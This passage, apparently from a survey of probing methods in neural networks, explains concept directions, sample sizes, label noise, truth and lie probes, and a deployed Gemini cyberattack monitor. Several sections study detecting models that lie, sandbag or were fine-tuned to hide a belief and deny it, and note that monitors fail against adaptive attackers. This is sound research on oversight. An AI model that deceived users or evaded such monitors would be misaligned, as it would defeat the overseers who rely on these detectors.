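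The images marked "absent" improved accuracy but caused another problem. Concepts with opposite meanings often became the most similar pairs. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive cosine with only one other concept, irregular blood vessels (0.11). Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negative set, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the average activation is p + r for regular vessels, p − r for irregular ones and 0 where vessels are absent, with p and r perpendicular. The two differences in means are then p + r and p − r, with cosine

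(|p|² − |r|²) / (|p|² + |r|²).

This is positive whenever p (having visible vessels at all) is larger than r (their regularity). Sampling error also tends to make it positive. If two arbitrary sets of images are each compared with the same negative set of equal size, the two differences in means have a cosine of about 0.5, because both include the sampling error in the negative set's average.

As with the politician probe, the negative examples partly define the concept. An analyst interested in irregularity could use regular vessels as the negative examples, as in a relative CAV. That would remove p, but the score would no longer show whether the network responds to visible vessels in general.

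Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many of the scores were consistent across layers for both kinds of negative example, and irregular features raised the malignant logit, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who checked only for significance, consistency and medical plausibility would probably have accepted the scores.

For the confounders, the problem was in the positive examples. The CAV for dark borders was sensitive mainly to the top of the image, so the team randomly flipped the training images. This improved accuracy and made more of the confounders' scores significant, but the CAV was still sensitive mainly to the top. The results for rulers were unclear even with accurate CAVs, because the score was above chance in one layer and below it in a later one, although the CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one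 percentage point.

### How many examples a direction needs

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had enough examples to measure sampling noise directly. Their dataset, Feature Stories, contains 1,000 short stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. In each of three language models, they computed the difference in means for every pair from different numbers of stories, then measured its AUC on held-out stories and the cosine between two such vectors computed from separate sets of stories. The table shows the median over all pairs, given as a range across the three models.

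| Stories per side | AUC | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories, the vectors already classify well but hardly agree with each other. If errors are independent and average out, the expected cosine with N stories is

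c = N / (N + K),

where K measures how much the stories vary relative to the effect of the concept. Values of K from 9 to 12.5 reproduce the first two rows. In the last two rows, each story and its opposite share a set-up and characters, and K is only 2.5 to 3. Whatever two matched stories have in common cancels in the subtraction, so matching reduces the noise about as much as collecting four times as many stories.

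The cosine between an estimated vector and the true direction is √c, or about 0.65 with eight stories. That is high enough to rank most stories correctly, because the errors are spread over thousands of dimensions and mostly cancel, but too low for comparing concepts. The vectors estimated for two names of the same concept would have a cosine of about 0.4, and an analyst might conclude that the network represents them differently. A high AUC therefore can't show that there are enough examples to interpret a direction, but splitting the examples in half and comparing the two resulting vectors can.

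Some concepts need more examples than others. In every model, the slowest 5% of pairs to converge included truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, and egoism and altruism. Vectors converged more slowly when the two sides used similar words, and word frequencies alone predicted the ranking by convergence speed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. This suggests that some of the vectors that converge quickly partly detect vocabulary, as Barenholtz found for emotions. Choosing concepts by how quickly their vectors converge would therefore favour those with distinctive words. A pilot with eight stories per side is still useful for planning a dataset, because its AUC already indicates which pairs will converge slowly.

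### When only some texts carry the concept

A probe dataset can have many examples but little evidence of the concept. Hai and Li study this for probes that detect demographic attributes such as gender. Every sentence in the usual tests contains a marker of the attribute, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but most sentences in ordinary text don't.

They call the share of texts with a marker the purity, α. The other texts are neutral and get a random label. The separation, s, is the distance between the average activations of the two marked groups, counted in standard deviations along the best direction, so s² = Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ. (In the two-dimensional example with stripes, s is 1.67.) The highest possible AUC is

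AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

Each term covers one kind of comparison between a random positive and a random negative example. With probability α², both are marked and the groups are s apart. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked and the distance is s/2, because neutral texts lie halfway between the groups in the model. Otherwise, neither is marked and the probe performs at chance.

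With α = 0.3 and s = 8, both values of Φ are almost 1:

AUC = 0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754.

Larger separations hardly help, since the limit at 30% purity is 0.755. Under these assumptions, a more flexible probe can't do better either, because neutral texts contain no information about their labels.

Hai and Li tested this on gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of attribute and model, although the separation ranged from 8 to 40. At 30% purity with 300 sentences, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. They attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to training on a limited sample. Neutral texts were close enough to the midpoint in 22 of the 24 combinations.

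The perfect scores also didn't show how much the results depended on the templates. When another model rewrote the sentences in more natural wording, the separation for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. With a marker in every sentence, the AUC fell only to 0.98, but at 30% purity the formula would now give 0.69.

### An absent concept or a weak test

A probe that does no better than guessing may mean that the layer doesn't represent the concept, or that the test had little chance of detecting it. To tell these apart, Hai and Li calculate how much the AUC varies by chance. If the scores have no relation to the labels, its standard deviation is

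σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)],

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples.

With 50 of each, σ₀ is 0.058. To have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true AUC must be about 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, or 0.64. Even if the marked groups are perfectly separable, an AUC of 0.64 requires a marker in about 16% of the texts. If only 5% have one, the best possible AUC is 0.55, and the test needs about 870 texts. A null result from 100 such texts is almost uninformative, and Hai and Li recommend reporting it as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

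These figures are for the best possible probe. In their simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum purity. Significance tests can also be too lenient. Treating five re-splits of the same data as independent experiments gave a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate an actual rate of 22 to 37%.

A null result from a large enough test is more informative, but it rules out only signals at least as strong as the one assumed in the calculation. A concept might have a smaller separation than an explicit word such as "woman", or the layer might store it in a form the probe can't read.

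### Wrong and disputed labels

Label noise includes neutral texts with random labels and clear examples with the wrong label. Suppose a random share η < 1/2 of the labels on each side is wrong. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the true class means and Δ = μ₊ − μ₋, the average of the examples labelled positive is (1 − η)μ₊ + ημ₋, and the difference in means becomes (1 − 2η)Δ. This vector is shorter than Δ but has the same direction, so random errors mainly increase the number of examples an analyst needs.

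Errors in the test labels also lower the measured score. If the AUC on correct labels is A, the measured AUC is

½ + (1 − 2η)(A − ½).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.90. A lower score on one concept than on another may therefore reflect worse labels rather than a weaker representation.

Systematic labelling errors are more harmful because they change which direction the method finds. If annotators mark English passages as French whenever they contain French names, the direction shifts towards "contains French names". Testing on examples labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error.

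Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Two dermatologists may draw the line between regular and irregular streaks in different places, and two financial experts may disagree about whether executive pay is a social or a governance matter. A majority vote gives a 3-to-2 decision the same label as a unanimous one. The analyst can instead set the label tᵢ to the share of annotators who said yes, since the logistic regression loss accepts any value between 0 and 1.

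Agreement between experts also provides a standard for judging the probe's accuracy. If a second dermatologist would match the labels for irregular streaks only 75% of the time, 75% accuracy is as good as one could expect from the probe. Without such a figure, it's hard to tell whether the low accuracies in the melanoma test come from the network, the small samples or the labels. To find out whether two annotators mean different things, an analyst could train a direction on each one's labels. If the two directions are less similar than directions trained on separate halves of one annotator's labels, sampling noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

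### Stories written from one sentence

In Feature Stories, the label of a story is the instruction that produced it. Scherbakov and colleagues define each pair of concepts in a sentence or two. The definition for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", for example, describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system without achieving it. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each generated ten set-ups for every concept pair in each combination of ten genres and five languages. From each set-up, the model wrote two stories, one for each concept. The resulting 2,072,000 stories cost about 500 dollars, or 0.48 dollars per concept pair.

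The team then ran the stories through six smaller models and took the difference in means for each pair, averaging over all tokens after the first 50. They require a named opposite because the direction depends on the negative examples as well as the label. If the negative examples for "calm" are stories about many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, the result is largely a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant. Using "anxious" as the opposite gives a more specific direction.

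The team tested whether the vectors depend on the kind of story by leaving out one group of stories, computing the vector from the rest, and using it to classify the left-out group. They also compared this vector with one computed from the left-out group alone. The last column shows the cosine expected from sampling error alone, calculated from the formula above with K = 2.75.

| Group left out | AUC on that group | Cosine with that group's own vector | Cosine expected from sampling |
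|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.991 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.985 |
| One of the two writing models | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 | 0.995 |

The direction depended more on which model wrote the examples than on their language, and changing the writing model shifted it far more than noise can explain. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal lacks this control. The result also shows that directions from different sources can differ and still classify each other's examples almost perfectly.

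These results come from synthetic stories, so Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real text. They took 128,000 conversations between users and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web, ranked them by how strongly their tokens matched each vector, and kept the top 128 for each side. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the marked words clearly expressed the concept. In each model family, all 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example, at least 1,025 had 16 or more, and at least 920 had 64 or more.

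These counts show that the vectors respond to something relevant outside the stories, but they don't measure how often the vectors are right. A pair could pass with one good example among many bad ones, and nobody counted the relevant texts that a vector missed. The test also needs a control for a judge that agrees too readily, such as showing it the same marked words with the name of an unrelated concept and counting how often it still agrees.

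To test steering, the team had gpt-oss-120b write neutral prompts on the theme of each pair, then added each vector at several layers and strengths. gpt-oss-120b also rated each reply from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low, averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at the best setting for each steered model. In one example, a model that had offered to explain its strengths called itself "the ultimate genius" when steered towards overclaiming.

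The remaining human work is choosing and defining the concepts. People chose the 1,036 pairs and decided what the opposite of each concept is and where one ends and the other begins. Language models helped draft the definitions. The choice of opposite matters because pairing "honesty" with "deception" would give different stories and a different direction than pairing it with "tactful silence".

### Agents that build a probe on request

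An agent can also search existing text for examples. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, a language model with access to a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the 64 tokens on either side. The agent can search for activations similar to a given one, read the surrounding text and propose a concept that the examples share. It then averages the activations of the examples that fit, and can subtract the average for negative examples, to obtain a direction. To check its guess, it removes this direction from the original activation and searches again. If texts about music were at the top of the first results but are missing from the second, the direction probably captured music.

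The agent can also write its own negative examples and run them through the model. These can resemble the positive examples in form but lack the suspected concept, and analysts often forget to include such near misses. The user gets the direction and a record of every search and calculation, so they can inspect the examples used to find it.

One test used ten named concepts, such as references to JSON objects in code. On negative examples that shared the topic but lacked the concept, HARP's AUC was 0.10 higher than that of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Each concept had only two to eight of these examples, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. HARP's performance also depends on its database. It described summaries of US bills badly at first because the database held few legal documents, and it improved once Balasubramanian and Feizi added some.

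The agent finds its positive examples by their similarity in activation space, so a direction built from them will separate them from other texts almost by construction. Testing whether the direction detects the named concept therefore requires labelled texts that the search did not select.

### Models that write, label and judge

When language models draft the definitions, write the examples and judge the results, the same error can affect every step and go undetected. Suppose the models writing the examples portray sycophancy as lavish praise. The vector will then respond to praise, the search will find flattering texts, and a judge model that also equates sycophancy with praise will confirm them as sycophantic. Quiet agreement with a user's false claim may never appear in the examples or count as a failure in the test.

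Scherbakov and colleagues reduce this risk by using two writing models and a judge from a third developer. The cosine of 0.87 between the writers' vectors shows that the writers differ, but it can't show a stereotype they share. All three models learned from large amounts of human text, probably much of it the same.

Human labels on natural text would avoid this circularity, and people wouldn't need to label texts for every concept. If people labelled 100 texts for each of 50 randomly chosen pairs, the 5,000 labels would estimate the judge's agreement with people to within about ten percentage points for each pair, and the average across pairs much more precisely. The texts should include some that the vectors ranked low, since top-ranked texts alone can't show what the vectors miss. At least two people should label each text, because a judge that disagrees with one person may agree with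 another.

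## Tests on new kinds of input and in deployed systems

A probe used as a detector has to work on inputs unlike the ones in its probe dataset. Researchers test this by keeping the probe fixed and changing either the inputs or the model that processes them. Most of these tests concern probes for truth and deception, several of which looked reliable until researchers tested them on a new kind of sentence.

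### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected language models to represent whether a sentence is true, because truth affects what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely than a true sentence to be followed by text calling it a misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics they took true sentences from tables of facts and made false ones by inserting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

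Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on patterns specific to the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% or 83%, depending on the language model. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on BERT's vectors for the sentences.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and got similar results. They then tested the classifiers on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

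| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negated sentences about companies in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, and it means that the classifiers tended to label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. They may have detected something like whether a sentence's words belong together, which hardly changes when "not" reverses the sentence's truth.

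Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data helped only a little, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably not found a representation of truth. But this second test was harsher than it looks, because negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data, so a classifier could ignore "not" with little loss of training accuracy. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences, so a classifier that had memorised "the earth orbits the sun" as true would probably have classified its negation as true as well.

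Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, responded by training a classifier on affirmative and negated statements together. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. Changing the training examples removed the failure on negation, so the original examples had caused it. But Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection still applies. Labelled statements can't distinguish truth from another property that coincides with it in the training data, and adding negations breaks only one such coincidence. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found another problem. Probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations unless the lie came at the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase about truth and lies to each conversation improved the probes significantly.

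### Ranking, threshold and label

A drop in accuracy on new inputs can have different causes, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one is at work.

On new kinds of input, the probe may no longer rank positive examples above negative ones, and its AUC then falls towards 0.5. An analyst can check whether the layer still contains the information by training a second probe on labelled examples of the new kind and comparing the two probes.

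All the scores may also shift up or down while their ranking stays the same, so the old threshold no longer fits. The AUC then stays the same even though the rate of false positives or false negatives changes. Measuring both error rates at the old threshold shows this change.

Finally, the probe may have tracked a property other than the labelled concept from the start. Its AUC can stay high on new inputs if the two still coincide. To detect this, the analyst needs examples in which they conflict, as truth and word association do in negated sentences. An AUC well below 0.5 on such examples is strong evidence that the probe tracks the other property.

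### Truth against obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built several datasets of conflicting examples. (Bürger is one of the team.) They asked whether a lie probe would flag a falsehood that a model states while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question they collected a true answer from the model as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model in character. They did this for 15 characters and three models, which gave 8,916 answers.

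The team first scored each answer after the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that had produced it. Most earlier probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the system prompt revealed the label, because every false answer followed a character's prompt. The team therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt and scored them again.

They also made three datasets in which truth conflicts with one other property. In the likelihood test, earlier questions with wrong answers make the false answer more probable. In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief. In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows how well some of the probes rank true answers above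 false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUC.

| Training examples of the probe | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
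| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, every earlier probe had an AUC below 0.5 except one that had already ranked the characters' answers backwards. An AUC of 0.032 means the probe nearly always rated false answers that obeyed instructions as more truthful than true answers that disobeyed them. Models are trained to answer truthfully, so truth and obedience usually go together, and these probes had mostly learned to detect obedience or something close to it.

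The last row shows the team's own probe. They added yes-or-no questions to the training data in which the system prompt demands the false answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The perfect compliance score is expected, because the training data contained the same conflict. The result for characters is better evidence, since no characters appeared in training. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the characters' answers in all three models.

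Passing such tests doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three conflict datasets, yet its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other property, which the team has not identified, must be distorting its scores.

### New kinds of lies and new collections of essays

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other scenarios. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading scenarios and 0.606 on sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Probes trained on the new scenarios reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. So those directions contained the information needed to detect deception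 in the new scenarios, but the role-play probe had weighted them badly.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of the 100 directions, called principal components, that would make the probe transfer better. A search guided by labels from the new scenarios found sets of 8 to 15 components. A probe on these sets, with weights still learned from role-play, reached an AUC of 0.929 on the harder insider trading scenario and 0.832 on sandbagging. This search shows how much improvement is possible, but an analyst without labels for the new scenario can't use it. They therefore had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on it, and rate how general the contrast seemed. The 19 components with the top rating in two runs gave an AUC of 0.881 for insider trading, 78% of the way from the original probe to the label-guided search. For sandbagging,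 where the original probe was weakest, they gave 0.662, only 25% of the way. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one source of training examples.

A more powerful detector doesn't solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had just lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but on other kinds the AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Combining more kinds of lie in training didn't improve transfer. Adding variety may do little if the same shortcut works in all the added examples. Von Klinski and colleagues, whose extra examples did help, chose them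 to separate truth from obedience.

Similar problems occur with concepts unrelated to lying. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 essays in nine collections and seven languages. They measured agreement between predicted and labelled levels with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises an error by the square of its size in levels. The probes averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the collections used in training, but 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of training. A predictor that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.141 below the probes in the first test and 0.043 below them in the second. On a new collection, therefore, most of what the probes could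 predict could also be predicted from these three lengths.

This drop has several possible causes. Leaving out a collection usually removes a language, a set of essay topics and a grading method together. The labels in one collection came from the course each student attended, while those in another came from comparisons between pairs of essays. Agreement would also fall if a probe ranked every essay correctly but placed it one level too high. Rank correlations within each new collection would show how well the probe still ranked the essays.

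### Probes on successor models

An analyst might also test a probe on the same inputs in a different model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that another company made by training the base model on a stronger model's outputs.

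The probes were trained on 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On held-out kinds of prompt, they had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. Moving to a successor model changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

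Simple geometry partly explains the small loss. If the groups are round Gaussian clouds and the difference between their means rotates by an angle θ away from the probe, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. A probe that could have reached an AUC of 0.90 would then reach 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt is long, rotated by similar amounts. Tsatsos recommends testing the old probe on the new model directly, since the angle is a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

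On new prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and benign ones that sound harmful, the probes' AUC for the base models fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. A classifier given only the text reached 0.64, so for one model the probe's advantage was just 0.03.

### Thresholds and false alarms

AUC doesn't show most of the practical problems with these probes. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the base-model probes flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful requests and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29 to 42% of the benign requests that merely sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes still ranked requests about as well, so the AUC hardly changed, but the threshold did not transfer and they flagged 38 to 68% of these benign requests.

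Tsatsos also tried the threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench. This threshold must have been stricter than the default, which suggests he set it on the probe's own training prompts, where overfitting inflates the scores. An analyst should set a threshold on held-out examples from the setting where the probe will run.

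Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute also found threshold failures in lie detection (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They compared lies that a prompt asks a model to tell with lies instilled by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One kind of model, for example, assumes in its private reasoning that the user is a woman, but denies having any idea of the user's gender when asked.

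They tested two activation probes. The Apollo probe, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on facts that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. Their own probe uses the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?". A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies to everyday instructions.

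The table gives medians for prompted lies, then for fine-tuned ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The last column gives the best balanced accuracy any threshold could reach at the AUC for fine-tuned lies, assuming Gaussian scores with equal spread.

| Detector | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
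| Apollo probe | 0.91, then 0.75 | 0.85, then 0.52 | 0.68 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87, then 0.75 | 0.81, then 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93, then 0.62 | 0.85, then 0.50 | 0.59 |

The two probes ranked fine-tuned lies equally well, but the Apollo probe's accuracy at its threshold was close to chance. About half of its drop in accuracy came from worse ranking and half from the threshold. The "Did you lie?" probe's drop came almost entirely from worse ranking, so a new threshold would hardly help it.

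Small mistakes in setting a threshold can also distort published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting the error lowered the 96% figure to 73.2%.

Across 31 models, the probes and the other detectors were all better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Still, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think it more plausible that such detectors could be one of several tools in an audit.

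### What counts as a lie

Some failures may come from wrong labels rather than from the probes. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements were false. For their own models, they kept only replies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected the model's output on other tasks, such as the gender it gave adjectives in a French translation.

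This verification is partly circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies leave some evidence. Detectors that use the same evidence also have an advantage in these tests. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

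Labels for prompted lies also have problems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) defines a lie as a wrong answer from a model that was instructed to deceive, to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe could score well on such labels by detecting the instruction. Hopkins and colleagues had a second language model review their labels with full information about each case, and it changed about a quarter of them.

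Whether a false claim made in role-play is a lie also depends on the definition. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its claims as lies because they contradict the answers it gives as an ordinary assistant. They justify this on practical grounds, since the user sees the same falsehood whatever the model "believes" in character. Someone who wanted to detect only an intention to mislead would label these answers differently, and might prefer a probe that doesn't flag them.

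Deception also doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would classify every such statement as true. To detect this kind of deception, an analyst would need examples of true but misleading statements labelled as deceptive.

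### A deployed probe in Gemini

Google DeepMind runs probes in the public version of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers' requests are hard to detect because they resemble requests from people defending a network and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions.

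The main advantage of a probe is its low cost. Having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service, while a probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. The best probes had about the same error as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Error here is a weighted combination of false positive and false negative rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

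The combined system uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When it sent 8% of requests to the language model, its error was lower than that of either method alone, though the error bars are wide. This costs about a twelfth as much as having the language model check every request. At another setting, the combination still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

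A second check matters because a probe's precision falls when attacks are rare. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, a probe that catches 80% of them and flags 1% of harmless requests will flag 80 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. A language model could review every flagged request by reading only about 1% of the traffic.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. Training on them cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so the team trained on short inputs and looked for probes that would carry over. Averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, flagged too many harmless long inputs. The team's replacement limits the average to a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

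score = max over t of ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ),

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and each sum runs over the ten tokens ending at t. A surrounding document of any length then can't dilute a harmful passage. (The full version has ten such sets of weights, and a small neural network transforms the activations first, so it is no longer a linear probe.)

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because they have more windows that could exceed the threshold by chance. If each window did so independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on long harmless inputs separately. Kramár and colleagues did so with a test set of long inputs from random traffic, and used no long inputs for training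 or for choosing the threshold. The new designs improved accuracy on long inputs, but the team found that broad generalisation also required more varied training examples. None of their techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

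## Comparisons with methods that need no labels, and the limits of a fixed list of concepts

Every probe described so far started from a concept that someone had already named, whereas researchers name the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training it. Since 2025, several teams have compared the two approaches on the same concepts. Their results measure how much labels help an analyst who already knows what to look for. It is harder to measure how much a list of known concepts leaves out, and the evidence about this comes from other kinds of study.

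### How an autoencoder gets its directions and their names

An SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from it:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training finds E, D, b and c. Each entry of z is a latent. It has a row of E, which determines when the latent is active, and a column of D, which is the direction the latent adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

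‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most latents at zero. A design called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the K largest latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for one layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

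Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the row of E is a filter in the sense described earlier, so researchers usually take the column of D as the concept direction.

There are far too many latents for people to name by hand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads some texts on which a latent has a high value and some on which it has a low value, then proposes a concept that the high-value texts share. To check the name, a language model labels more texts for that concept, and the analyst measures how well the labels agree with the latent's values.

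These names can be as wrong as a probe's label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

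A concept may also have no latent of its own. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. Other SAEs merge concepts that often occur together, or have a general latent that stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead.

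### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were automatically generated names of SAE latents for those layers. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary replies to other instructions served as negative examples. Each concept's training set cost less than a cent. The test set also had harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

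The team scored steering with the harmonic mean of three ratings from a language model, each from 0 to 2. Scherbakov and colleagues later adapted this measure for Feature Stories. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting the model itself | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
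| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
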